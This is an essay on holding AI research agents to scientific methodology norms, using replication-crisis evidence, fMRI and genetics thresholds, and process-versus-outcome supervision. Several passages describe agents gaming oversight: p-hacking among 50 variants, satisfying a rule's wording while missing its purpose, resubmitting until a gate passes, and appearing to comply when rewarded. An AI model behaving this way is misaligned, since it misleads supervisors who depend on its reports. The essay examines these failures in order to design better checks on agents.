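# Scientific methodology norms as checks on AI research agents

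## Judging research by its method rather than its result

A methodology norm is a written, publicly defended rule about how researchers should plan, analyse or report a study, or make it repeatable. Journals, funders and scientific societies keep such rules because readers can seldom tell from a finding alone whether to believe it. Human scientists wrote these rules for each other, but the rules could also serve as checks on AI research agents. These are systems, built on a language model (a program that produces text and code), that carry out several steps of a study with little human help, such as planning an experiment, writing and running the code, analysing the output and drafting the paper. Agents can produce findings faster than people can verify them. One response is to hold agents to the rules of scientific method and treat compliance as a partial substitute for checking the result,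 though it is hard to say how much checking it can replace.

### What research agents do

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, plots and analyses the data, writes the manuscript and then reviews its own manuscript. One of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions, so passing is modest evidence of quality.

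The volume is much larger inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The figure is self-reported, and OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary. Running time is also a crude measure, since an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds something. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. People still steer much of this work. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

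In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) at Google Cloud AI Research make a bolder claim, also about their own product. They report that their agent beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems. Deployment may also soon shift from single projects to populations of thousands of agents that work on many questions at once. *A Society of Researchers* (2026), a paper from October, describes this shift and proposes to govern the agents with the institutions of science: labs, calls for proposals, peer review and conferences. In that design, the human issues calls for proposals instead of assigning tasks. Probably no one would read every paper, so oversight would depend heavily on the checks these institutions apply.

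### Supervising the steps or the answer

Outcome-based supervision judges or rewards a system for its final result, while process-based supervision does so for the steps it takes. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its answers are all whole numbers, so a program can mark them against a key.

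In the outcome-based condition, a model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it further on those with the correct final answer, regardless of the steps. In the process-based condition, they trained the model to imitate complete human-written solutions. The two models had similar final-answer error rates on the test problems, 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the imitation-trained model. The researchers then asked human annotators to look for mistakes in the steps of solutions where each model had reached the correct answer. The annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's.

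In one of these problems, a man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model calculated six masks a day, reasoned that there are two days in a day, and multiplied by two to get twelve, which is the right answer. A supervisor with only the answer key would have given that solution full reward.

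Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which are separate models whose scores help to select better solutions or train a system to produce them. Their best system used one to cut the share of correct answers with faulty working to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work. Although that reward model had learned from final answers alone, its scores agreed more often with the annotators' verdicts on individual steps (85%) than with the answer labels it had learned from (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that the effect may be peculiar to arithmetic, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In empirical research, a wrong step such as dropping the inconvenient half of a dataset can lead straight to the result that the supervisor was hoping for.

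Uesato and colleagues generally recommend outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. They also argue that a system rewarded for a final score gains by corrupting the score, whereas a system judged on each action by itself gains nothing from the later effects of tampering. However, process-based feedback requires someone who understands the steps. An engineer can score a computer chip layout by its area and power consumption without knowing how to design one, but judging the design process takes an expert.

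Later evidence from mathematics supports the same conclusion. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a larger 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues, in which a process-supervised model solved 78% of a set of competition problems and clearly outperformed an outcome-supervised one. The paper leaves open whether this advantage carries over to medicine, law or biology, where reasoning is less orderly and people disagree more about what counts as an error. Judging research agents by scientific method assumes that it does, at least in part.

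### An endorsed method and a correct result

Process-based supervision depends on endorsement, which is the approval of a step as good. Endorsement can come from a person, a group or a written standard, and it can be given to an incorrect step or withheld from a correct one.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis released on 20 November 2026 is a case of a correct result without an endorsed argument. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had resisted proof since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. Instead of a paper that referees could review, he published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs in which a small core program, the kernel, checks each inference against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines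 to check new results* explains that no human could read a proof of that length, but a computer can check it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. The 22 November draft of his guide for human readers ran to 265 pages but still reduced the theorem to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the machine checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof.

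Conversely, a sound method can produce a false result. Suppose a hospital tests a drug that has no effect. The doctors assign patients at random, write down their analysis in advance, apply the usual statistical threshold of 5% and report everything. About one such trial in twenty will still show an effect. Any referee would endorse the method, yet the result would be false even though nobody made a mistake, because the method has an error rate. The problem is worse when the endorsed method is itself faulty, as whole fields of human science have discovered about theirs. An endorsement is therefore evidence for a result, and its strength depends on how often results with the same endorsement turn out to be wrong.

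### Why the endorsement should come from written rules

The simplest source of endorsement is a single rater, human or machine, who reads the agent's work and approves it or doesn't. The arithmetic experiment suggests how much then depends on the rater, even when the problems are grade-school level and the annotators had a reference solution. The outcome-trained model's 19.8% rate of faulty working was an average over annotators. The rate falls to 7.9% if only the mistakes that both annotators saw count, and rises to 31.7% if one annotator's objection is enough. The imitation-trained model's range, 4.8% to 18.0%, overlaps with this one, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

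Under a written norm, a rater still has to decide whether a study complied, but that is a narrower question than whether the study is good. Two strangers can usually agree on whether an agent filed its analysis plan before it saw the data, even if they never agree on the study's quality.

Written norms have other advantages over private judgement. Because they are public, the company that built the agent, the client who pays for the study and an outside critic can all apply the same text and dispute each other's reading of it. People have argued over the better-known norms for years, so a newcomer can look up the objections. The norms do not change while a study is under way, which makes it harder for a supervisor who likes a finding to relax the standard for it. They are also the same for every study; if they varied, a comparison across thousands of agent-written papers would mean little.

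The Lean episode shows some of this even where machines did the checking. Torres notes that eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any proof claimed to be checked in Lean: whether the statement in code means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the library builds without errors, whether the theorem proved at the end is the one announced, and whether the proof depends on a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through his criteria one by one. Because he had posted them before the announcement, nobody could suspect the communities of fitting the test to the proof. Written norms also have drawbacks because they are stable and public. A stable rule that is wrong stays wrong for every study it governs, and an agent can read a public rule too, so it may satisfy the wording and miss the purpose.

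Rules of method add little when a proof checker or a quick experiment can settle the matter. If an agent claims to have written a faster sorting program, for example, the supervisor can time it. Norms matter most when the decisive test is slow, expensive or impossible to run, as with claims that a diet prevents heart disease over twenty years or that a reform improved schools. Recchia and colleagues observe that even domain experts often find AI-generated solutions difficult to verify. OpenAI's success rates for agents cover only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, so they exclude the work for which a supervisor would most need another reason to trust the agent.

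### An example study and the terms it needs

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to improve a system that answers factual questions. The existing system, the baseline, gets 700 of 1,000 test questions right, or 70%. The agent tries 50 variants, changing the instructions, the settings and the way the system looks things up. It reports one of them, which gets 730 right, as an improvement from 70% to 73%. Would that variant also do better than the baseline on new questions?

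The usual starting point is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. People often misread it as the probability that the gain is luck. If the agent treats the baseline's 70% as exact, the p-value for 730 correct answers is about 0.04. If it treats the two scores as separate samples, each with its own random error, the p-value is about 0.14. A test that pairs the answers question by question fits this design best, and its result depends on how often the two systems disagree. The p-value is about 0.003 if they differ on 100 questions and about 0.08 if they differ on 300. By the common convention that a p-value below 0.05 is "statistically significant", the same 30 extra correct answers may or may not be significant. None of these calculations accounts for the other 49 variants.

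Statisticians use the term researcher degrees of freedom for choices like these, defensible decisions in design and analysis that can change a result. P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting only the one that gives the wanted result. It does not require bad faith. An agent told to find an improvement might run all the tests above and report only the one that came out at 0.04, without stating anything false.

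The false-positive rate is the share of cases without a real effect in which a test declares one. A valid test with a 0.05 threshold holds this rate at 5%. The share of declared effects that are false is a different quantity, which also depends on how many of the tested ideas work. Suppose a group of agents tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, and the test detects 80 of those. It will also declare an effect for about 45 of the 900 ideas that do not work (5%), so about 45 of the 125 declared effects, or 36%, are false.

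Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code, as when someone re-runs the winning variant on the original 1,000 questions and again gets 730. Replicability means getting a consistent result from new data, which here would be a fresh set of questions. The ScientistTwo project audits its papers for reproducibility by re-running the released code, and also checks that the references exist and that the written method matches the program. This audit catches invented numbers, but re-running the winning variant would give 730 whether the agent had tried one variant or fifty.

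### Four families of rules and three ways to use them

The norms that bear on such a study fall into four families, each a response to a particular kind of error.

- Preregistration is recording the hypotheses, design and analysis plan, with a date, before seeing the results, and it guards against passing off an idea that came from the data as a prediction.
- Statistical conventions, such as significance thresholds and corrections for running many tests, guard against mistaking chance variation for an effect.
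- Reporting checklists, such as CONSORT for randomised trials, list what a study report must disclose, so that authors cannot leave out the details a reader needs to judge the work, patients who dropped out for instance.
- Reproducibility standards require authors to share data, code and a description of the computing set-up, because otherwise a programming slip or an unreported step can produce a result that nobody else is able to regenerate or correct.

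A supervisor can apply any of these norms as an instruction, a gate or a reward. An instruction is included in the text that the agent receives at the start, telling it, for example, to record its plan and report every variant it tries. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't prove that the agent followed the norm. The agent may lose track of the instruction halfway through a long task, so the supervisor still has to check what it did.

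A gate is a check that the work must pass before anyone accepts it. In the example study, a reviewer or a script might refuse any report that lacks a complete list of the variants. The integrity audit of ScientistTwo can serve as a gate, and so can peer review in *A Society of Researchers*. How well a gate works depends on who operates it and how often the agent may try again. Clune's AI Scientist reviews its own papers, and it may well miss the same flaws when reviewing that it missed when writing. An agent that can resubmit without limit, and learns each time why it failed, can search for a report that passes, much as it searched for the best variant.

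When the norm is used as a reward, a grader scores the agent's studies for compliance, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Uesato and colleagues did this on a small scale by rewarding a model for steps that a reward model, trained on annotators' marks, judged to be correct. Of these uses of the norm, only reward changes the agent. It reinforces whatever the grader can see, which may include merely appearing to comply. A complete list of 50 variants is therefore some evidence of how an agent works if nobody trained it to produce such lists. If the agent was rewarded for tidy lists, a supervisor would want to compare the list with a record of what the agent ran.

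## What the replication crisis shows about accepted methods

Human scientists have some measurements of how often accepted methods lead to wrong results. Over the past fifteen years or so, psychologists and then researchers in other fields repeated large numbers of published studies and found that many of the results did not replicate, a discovery now called the replication crisis. The original studies had passed peer review, often at leading journals, and most used methods their fields considered normal.

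### Repeating published studies

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, all published in 2008. Its 270 contributors used the original materials where they could get them, sent their plans to the original authors for comment and registered each plan publicly before running the study. Each team tested one key result, usually from the last experiment in the paper. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. The replications had enough participants that about 89 of those 97 should have been statistically significant again if the original effects were real and accurately measured, but only 35 (36%) were.

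That count uses the most common definition of a successful replication, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Under this definition, a replication with a p-value of 0.06 fails even if it finds nearly the same effect, and one that finds a far smaller effect succeeds if its sample is large enough. The collaboration therefore tried other measures. In 47% of cases, the original effect lay inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the new data. The replication teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. Pooling each original with its replication left 68% of the effects significant, but this measure includes the original result in the test of whether it replicated. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the originals to 0.20 in the replications.

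The cancer biology project covered preclinical research, the laboratory and animal work that comes before trials in patients. Its team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers and finished 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the obstacles. For example, the data needed to calculate the original effect sizes were publicly accessible for just 4 of the 193 experiments. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compares 158 effects with the originals in seven ways. Five of these were yes-or-no measures that suited both positive results and null results, where the original experiment showed no effect. Of the positive effects, 40% passed at least three of the five measures, as did 80% of the null effects, though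 there were only 15 null effects. By the simpler standard of statistical significance in the same direction, 43% of positive effects replicated, against an expected 87%. The median positive effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments.

The newest and broadest results come from SCORE, a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US military, funded to study the credibility of social and behavioural science. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, drawing claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests of 274 of these claims, from 164 papers. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.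 Even so, only 49% of the papers replicated, in the sense that the new result was statistically significant and in the original direction. The rate was 55% when every claim was counted separately. Across the thirteen measures of success that the researchers applied, rates ranged from 29% to 75%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

A single replication rate therefore means little without the definition of success used to calculate it. The drop in effect sizes is harder to dismiss, since typical effects shrank by half or more in all three projects.

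The psychology project also found that studies with stronger original evidence replicated more often, while the original team's experience and expertise made little difference. Of the studies with an original p-value below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 24% (8 of 34) of those with a p-value above 0.02. If the agent in the example study reported its p-value of 0.04, its result would fall in this weaker group.

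### How accepted analysis produces false findings

One explanation for these rates is that ordinary data analysis produced many more false positives than the 5% threshold implied. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, examined this with a simulation. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no real effect in them, normally with two conditions and 20 observations in each, and analysed every sample as a flexible researcher might. They allowed four liberties, each of which raised the false-positive rate above 5%:

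- measuring two related outcomes, then testing each one and their average (9.5%);
- adding ten observations per condition if the first test was not significant (7.7%);
- running the analysis with and without an adjustment for gender (11.7%);
- running three conditions and reporting any two of them, or the trend across all three (12.6%).

A researcher who took all four liberties would find a significant effect in 60.7% of samples. A reviewer would see only the analysis that gave a significant result, and might find any one of these choices reasonable.

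The three psychologists then did the same with real people. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song, and asked for their dates of birth. When they adjusted for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger than the control group (p = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's date of birth, yet the participants were real, the statistical test was legitimate and every statement in the write-up was true.

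In 2011, Simmons and his co-authors called it "accepted practice" to explore several analyses and report only what worked. In roughly 30 articles that used reaction times, they found that researchers' cut-offs for discarding slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of those cut-offs was necessarily wrong, so an author could defend whichever gave the best result. They also cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results.

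The 60.7% figure is easy to misuse because it comes from a simulation, which can show how badly flexible analysis can go wrong but not how many researchers took all four liberties at once. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) observes that many articles have cited Simmons and colleagues' paper as a sign that false positives are in fact common in psychology. Simmons and colleagues thought their estimates might be too low, because they had left out other common liberties such as excluding some participants.

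### The share of positive findings that are true

The earlier example of 1,000 tested ideas is one case of a general formula for how many of a literature's positive findings are true. Power in this formula is the test's chance of detecting an effect that exists:

share of positive findings that are true = (share true × power) / (share true × power + share false × false-positive rate).

In that example, the share of positive results that are true is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 60% while power stays at 0.8, the share falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%. Flexible analysis would also detect more of the real effects, but even if it detected all of them, the share would be only 16%.

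| Hypotheses that are true | Power | False-positive rate | Positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 60% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 60% | 57% |

When only 1% of the hypotheses tested are true, strict testing does about as badly as very loose testing does when 10% are true. AI agents can generate speculative hypotheses with little effort, so an agent could follow every statistical convention and still produce mostly false findings because most of its hypotheses were poor. The Open Science Collaboration cites a well-known theoretical analysis by John Ioannidis, who estimated that more than half of research results are false. The reliability of such estimates depends on their inputs, and nobody has directly measured how many hypotheses in a field are true.

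### Standard methods that were themselves at fault

In psychology, the threshold for statistical significance would have worked if researchers had fixed their analyses in advance, but flexible analysis undermined it. In some other fields, the standard method was itself unsound, so even a scrupulous researcher would often have reached wrong conclusions.

Candidate-gene studies are one example. From the 1990s, researchers studying conditions like depression chose a gene with a plausible biological role, such as one involved in transporting the brain chemical serotonin. They compared its variants in a few hundred people and applied the usual 5% threshold. But single common variants have tiny effects on traits like depression, so samples of that size had little power, and the guesses from biology were mostly poor. If 1% of the guesses were right and power was 0.1, then by the formula about 2%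 of the positive findings would be true. In 2019, Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of between roughly 62,000 and 443,000 people. As a group, these genes had no stronger association with depression than other genes. The field has since moved to scans of the whole genome with a far stricter threshold.

The other example comes from functional MRI, which measures activity in many thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Researchers often mark every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, group neighbouring marked voxels into clusters, and call a cluster significant if it is larger than chance would produce. How large chance clusters get depends on how closely neighbouring voxels resemble each other. The standard formulas assumed that this resemblance fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more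 slowly and varies across the brain, so chance produces larger clusters than the formulas predicted.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the method on brain scans of 499 healthy people at rest, running 3 million group analyses with different designs as if the people had been performing tasks. Nobody had, so any effect the software found was false. The method should have reported a false cluster somewhere in the brain in 5% of analyses. Nichols wrote afterwards, in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), that the rate was 50% or more with a lenient preliminary threshold of 0.01. With a stricter threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but still almost always above 5%. The figures varied with the data and the settings; Alzforum's *Software Flaw Casts Doubt on Past Task fMRI Studies* gives 20 to 40% for one dataset with lenient settings. A permutation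 test, which estimates the role of chance by reshuffling the data, was accurate in most cases. Functional MRI was 25 years old by then, and Eklund and his co-authors noted that nobody had validated its most common statistical methods on real data.

The scale of the damage is uncertain. The original paper implied that the problem affected about 40,000 studies, a number Nichols came to regret and the journal corrected. He roughly estimated that 15,000 papers had used cluster inference with a correction for multiple testing, about 3,500 of them with the lenient threshold. Strong effects in those papers probably hold up, but weak ones may be noise. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply to the paper, objects that the method fails only when the preliminary threshold is lenient, and that experts already knew this. The first claim is disputable, given the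 results at the stricter threshold. If experts did know, there is even more reason not to rely on a method's acceptance, since thousands of papers with the lenient threshold passed review anyway.

### Broken rules, unsound rules and rules kept in form only

These episodes involve three different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes researchers break a rule that would have protected them. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), looking back on their paper, recall that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcomes, conditions or participants to reach significance. They write that everyone knew this was wrong, but only in the way that jaywalking is wrong, until the simulations showed how much harm it did. In brain imaging, a test on thousands of voxels needs a correction for the number of tests, but *An Updated Survey on Statistical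 Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier survey in which 41% of 241 studies reported no formal correction. When rules are broken, the remedy is to detect the violations. If the supervisor in the example study had told the agent to report every variant and it reported only one, a record of its runs would reveal the omission.

An unsound rule is a different problem, because enforcing it does not help. A brain researcher who applied cluster inference at the lenient setting, as the software manual described, would still have had the inflated error rate. The remedy is to test the rule on cases where the right answer is known and change it if it fails. In the example study, a rule might let the agent use the same 1,000 questions both to pick the best of 50 variants and to report that variant's accuracy. The agent could follow this rule and still overstate the gain.

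Researchers can also follow a rule without serving its purpose. Simmons and colleagues had recommended disclosing all measures, conditions and exclusions, and collecting at least 20 observations per condition. They later examined 23 articles in three leading journals that cited their paper for its recommendations. The most common kind of citation mentioned only the minimum of 20, which they considered the least important recommendation, and several of the studies had barely exceeded it. A sample of 20 per group is too small even to detect reliably that men are heavier than women. Only 4 of the 23 articles cited the paper for full disclosure, although others may have disclosed everything without saying so. One article from 2012 cited the paper to defend a small sample, on the grounds that a larger one might have produced a false positive. The example agent would be doing something similar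 if it listed all 50 variants in an appendix but calculated its p-value as if it had tried only one. The supervisor therefore has to check whether the work serves the rule's purpose, which takes more judgement than counting participants or looking for a list.

It isn't always obvious which failure has occurred. The same three psychologists described flexible analysis as accepted practice in 2011 and as known wrongdoing in 2018. Both descriptions may be right, because the written threshold of 5% stayed the same while what researchers tolerated in applying it changed. A supervisor who finds an agent trying several analyses and reporting only one should check whether the written rules forbid this before concluding that the agent broke them.

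### What a failed replication does not prove

Defenders of the original studies have some good replies, the most important being that a failed replication does not prove the original result false. The Open Science Collaboration itself wrote that its project had not established whether any of the effects were true or false. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A later team has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on why the original worked. A successful replication does not prove the original right either, because a design flaw shared by both studies can produce the same wrong answer twice.

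The psychology project's replication rate of 36% does not show how many of the original effects were real. Suppose every replication had the average power of 92%. If all 97 effects were real but half as large as reported, about 39% of the replications would succeed. But the rate would also be about 36% if three in eight of the effects were as large as reported and the rest did not exist. The p-values of the failed replications were spread almost evenly, as they would be if most of those replications had no effect to find. The low rate therefore seems likely to reflect a mixture of false and exaggerated results, but the proportions are unknown. A decline was also to be expected because the projects repeated mainly positive results, and studies that overestimate an effect by chance are more likely to report one.

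Another reply is that fields differ, so a bad record in one should not count against another. In the 2015 project, 25% of social psychology effects replicated, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology. The SCORE results give this argument less support. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure is based on 13 papers, and chance could easily account for the differences between disciplines. Cancer biology uses quite different methods and had a similar rate. These results are not evidence about fields that nobody has sampled.

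Finally, scientists used scientific methods to find these faults, and many then changed how they work. Simmons and colleagues estimate that almost no psychologists posted their data or preregistered their studies in 2010, and that both had become much more common by the time they looked back. The Center for Open Science cautions that reforms since 2018 may have made newer research more repeatable than the papers SCORE sampled, though this leaves open how much preregistration contributes. This self-correction was slow and took a lot of work. Agents could add findings to a literature much faster than scientists corrected these faults, and an agent built on a language model has probably learned what normal analysis looks like partly from papers that used the unreformed methods.

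### What acceptance is worth to a supervisor

A field's acceptance of a method is weak evidence that the method is reliable until someone has measured its error rate. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks out which ideas deserve a clinical trial. The replication results suggest that this research recommends many findings that do not hold up, but they argue that its performance needs much more study, including how well it detects real effects. Before relying on a research method, a supervisor needs to know both how often it produces false positives and how often it misses real effects.

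Expert judgement can partly substitute for running a replication. In SCORE, two ways of collecting people's forecasts predicted whether a claim would replicate with 76% and 78% accuracy, on the best-performing measure for each. Three automated systems did not predict replication consistently well, though this is weak evidence about newer language models. SCORE also found that different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a supervisor should be wary of relying on one easy check in place of the others.

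The brain-imaging test suggests the more direct approach of trying the method where the answer is known. For the example study, a supervisor could prepare 100 tasks in which none of the 50 available variants is better than the baseline, for instance because they differ only in irrelevant wording or in the random numbers the system uses. The share of these tasks in which the agent still reports an improvement estimates the false-positive rate of the agent and its rules together. Planting a real improvement in another 100 tasks would show how often the agent misses one. A hundred tasks could not distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 8%, but they would easily reveal a rate of 50%. The tasks should use real questions and system outputs wherever possible, because the formulas for brain clusters failed on a feature of real scans that their assumptions left out.

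## Choosing which rules apply and who may change them

Before an agent starts work, its supervisor has to decide which field's standard of evidence it should meet, and these standards differ widely. In the example study, the agent's best variant answered 730 of 1,000 questions correctly, against 700 for the baseline. The table shows the score it would have needed under each of four fields' conventions, if the baseline's 70% were exact and the agent had tried only one variant.

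| Field | Usual standard for a positive finding | Chance of passing one test with no real effect | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much of social science | p below 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 729 |
| Particle physics | five standard deviations | about 1 in 3.5 million | 773 |
| Genome-wide studies | p below 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 20 million | 779 |
| Machine learning | a higher score on a shared test set | often not calculated | 701 |

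### Why the conventions differ

The 5% significance threshold owes a lot to convenience. The statistician Ronald Fisher mostly used levels of 5% and 1% in his work on biology and farming, and he did not mean them as a rule for all of science. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* notes that these levels suited a time when computers were rare and researchers looked up critical values in printed tables.

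Particle physicists set their discovery threshold at five standard deviations by estimating how often chance would produce a false signal. In the 1960s they searched for new particles as bumps in histograms. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) recounts a 1968 estimate by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance produces a bump of four standard deviations about once in 32,000 tries, so several false signals would appear every year. At five standard deviations, physicists could expect one roughly every 35 years. They also wanted a strict threshold because a false discovery could redirect the whole field's research. Weaker signals still sometimes disappear. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes two experiments that saw signals of 3.9 and 3.4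 standard deviations at about the same mass, both of which vanished with more data.

Physicists often make an exception when established theory already predicts a process, accepting three standard deviations as evidence for it. But *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) says that many physicists no longer know where the usual threshold came from, and that some may apply it without much thought.

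The genome-wide threshold is so low because it applies the 5% convention to a whole study, which runs about a million independent tests. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Justify your alpha* that geneticists still hold the overall false-positive rate at 5% and use the low threshold only to correct for the number of tests.

Machine learning researchers usually compare systems by their scores on a shared test set, called a benchmark, and often leave out error bars, which show how much a score could vary by chance. *UGG* (2026), a paper on a model for geometry, answers "No" to a checklist question about error bars and explains that it reports standard benchmark metrics. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models of nuclear fission and fusion, defends the omission by arguing that a benchmark's merit does not depend on the significance of individual scores.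 That is a fair defence for a benchmark, but it doesn't help the example agent, because the agent's whole claim is that one score is better than another.

The pace of publication also affects which rules a field adopts, so a field may lack a rule only because the rule was inconvenient. Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, found that none of the top twenty AI journals offered registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study before its results exist. Most leading AI conferences have one deadline a year and a single round of review, which leaves no time to review the plan separately. Despite his title, Gundersen concluded that registered reports would benefit the field.

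These reasons help a supervisor judge whether a convention fits a particular study. The example agent works in machine learning, but it searched through 50 variants for the best one, so its problem is more like that of a geneticist than that of a psychologist with a single planned comparison. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) states the general rule that a result supports a claim only if the researchers ran the study the way the statistical method assumes.

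### Where rules get their authority

Some rules gain authority because many experts agreed on them through an open procedure. CONSORT, the checklist for reports of randomised trials, is the best-known example. For the 2025 version, its organisers reviewed the research literature and listed possible changes. They then put these to 317 participants in a Delphi survey, in which people rate proposals, see how others rated them, and rate them again. Thirty experts discussed the results at a two-day meeting. This procedure lets critics object and makes it hard for one group to write the rule to suit itself, but it measures only how far the participants agree.

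Drug regulators have more direct power, because they can refuse to approve a drug. In 1998, an international council of regulators and drug companies issued ICH E9, the regulators' guideline on trial statistics. Under it, companies should describe the main features of the analysis in the trial protocol and settle the full plan before anyone learns which patients received which treatment. Only analyses planned in the protocol can count as confirmatory. A company can change its plan only before it knows which choice would help.

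Journals and conferences decide what gets published, and a few editors can change a norm quickly. *Genetics in psychiatry* describes a *Nature Genetics* editorial that set criteria for accepting genetic association studies, including large samples and small p-values. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* reports that the *American Sociological Review* advises authors against using the 10% significance level. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) reports that physics journals are very reluctant to let authors write "discovery" in a title or abstract for results below five standard deviations. Conference policy can be much weaker. On the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, authors state whether they report error bars, but they may answer "No" with a justification, which makes the omission visible without correcting it.

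A supervisor who adopts one of these rules also adopts its original purpose. ICH E9 protects patients and public budgets from companies with a stake in the result, so it is a good model for rules governing an agent told to find an improvement.

### A threshold that changed and one that did not

Geneticists changed their threshold after candidate-gene studies failed. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* describes a typical one, which tested nine variants of one gene in 40 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and 42 without. Four variants passed the 5% threshold. None would have remained significant after correction for nine tests, and none showed an association in the far larger UK Biobank database.

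Two separate arguments led to significance thresholds of similar size. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* starts from an estimate that testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters amounts to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has roughly 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 tests, or about a million. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives 5 × 10⁻⁸. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) used permutation tests on real British data in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* and reached 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

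The other argument starts from the odds that a finding is true. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* reconstructs the reasoning of the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British research group, in 2007. The consortium assumed odds of 1 to 100,000 that any given variant was associated with the disease and a 50% chance of detecting a real association. It wanted ten true findings for every false one:

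threshold = (prior odds × power) / desired odds = (1/100,000 × 0.5) / 10 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The consortium reported 21 associations at this threshold, and other researchers have replicated nearly all of them. The field later settled on the stricter 5 × 10⁻⁸. The threshold isn't the only reason the findings replicated, because samples also grew, in some studies to more than 100,000 people.

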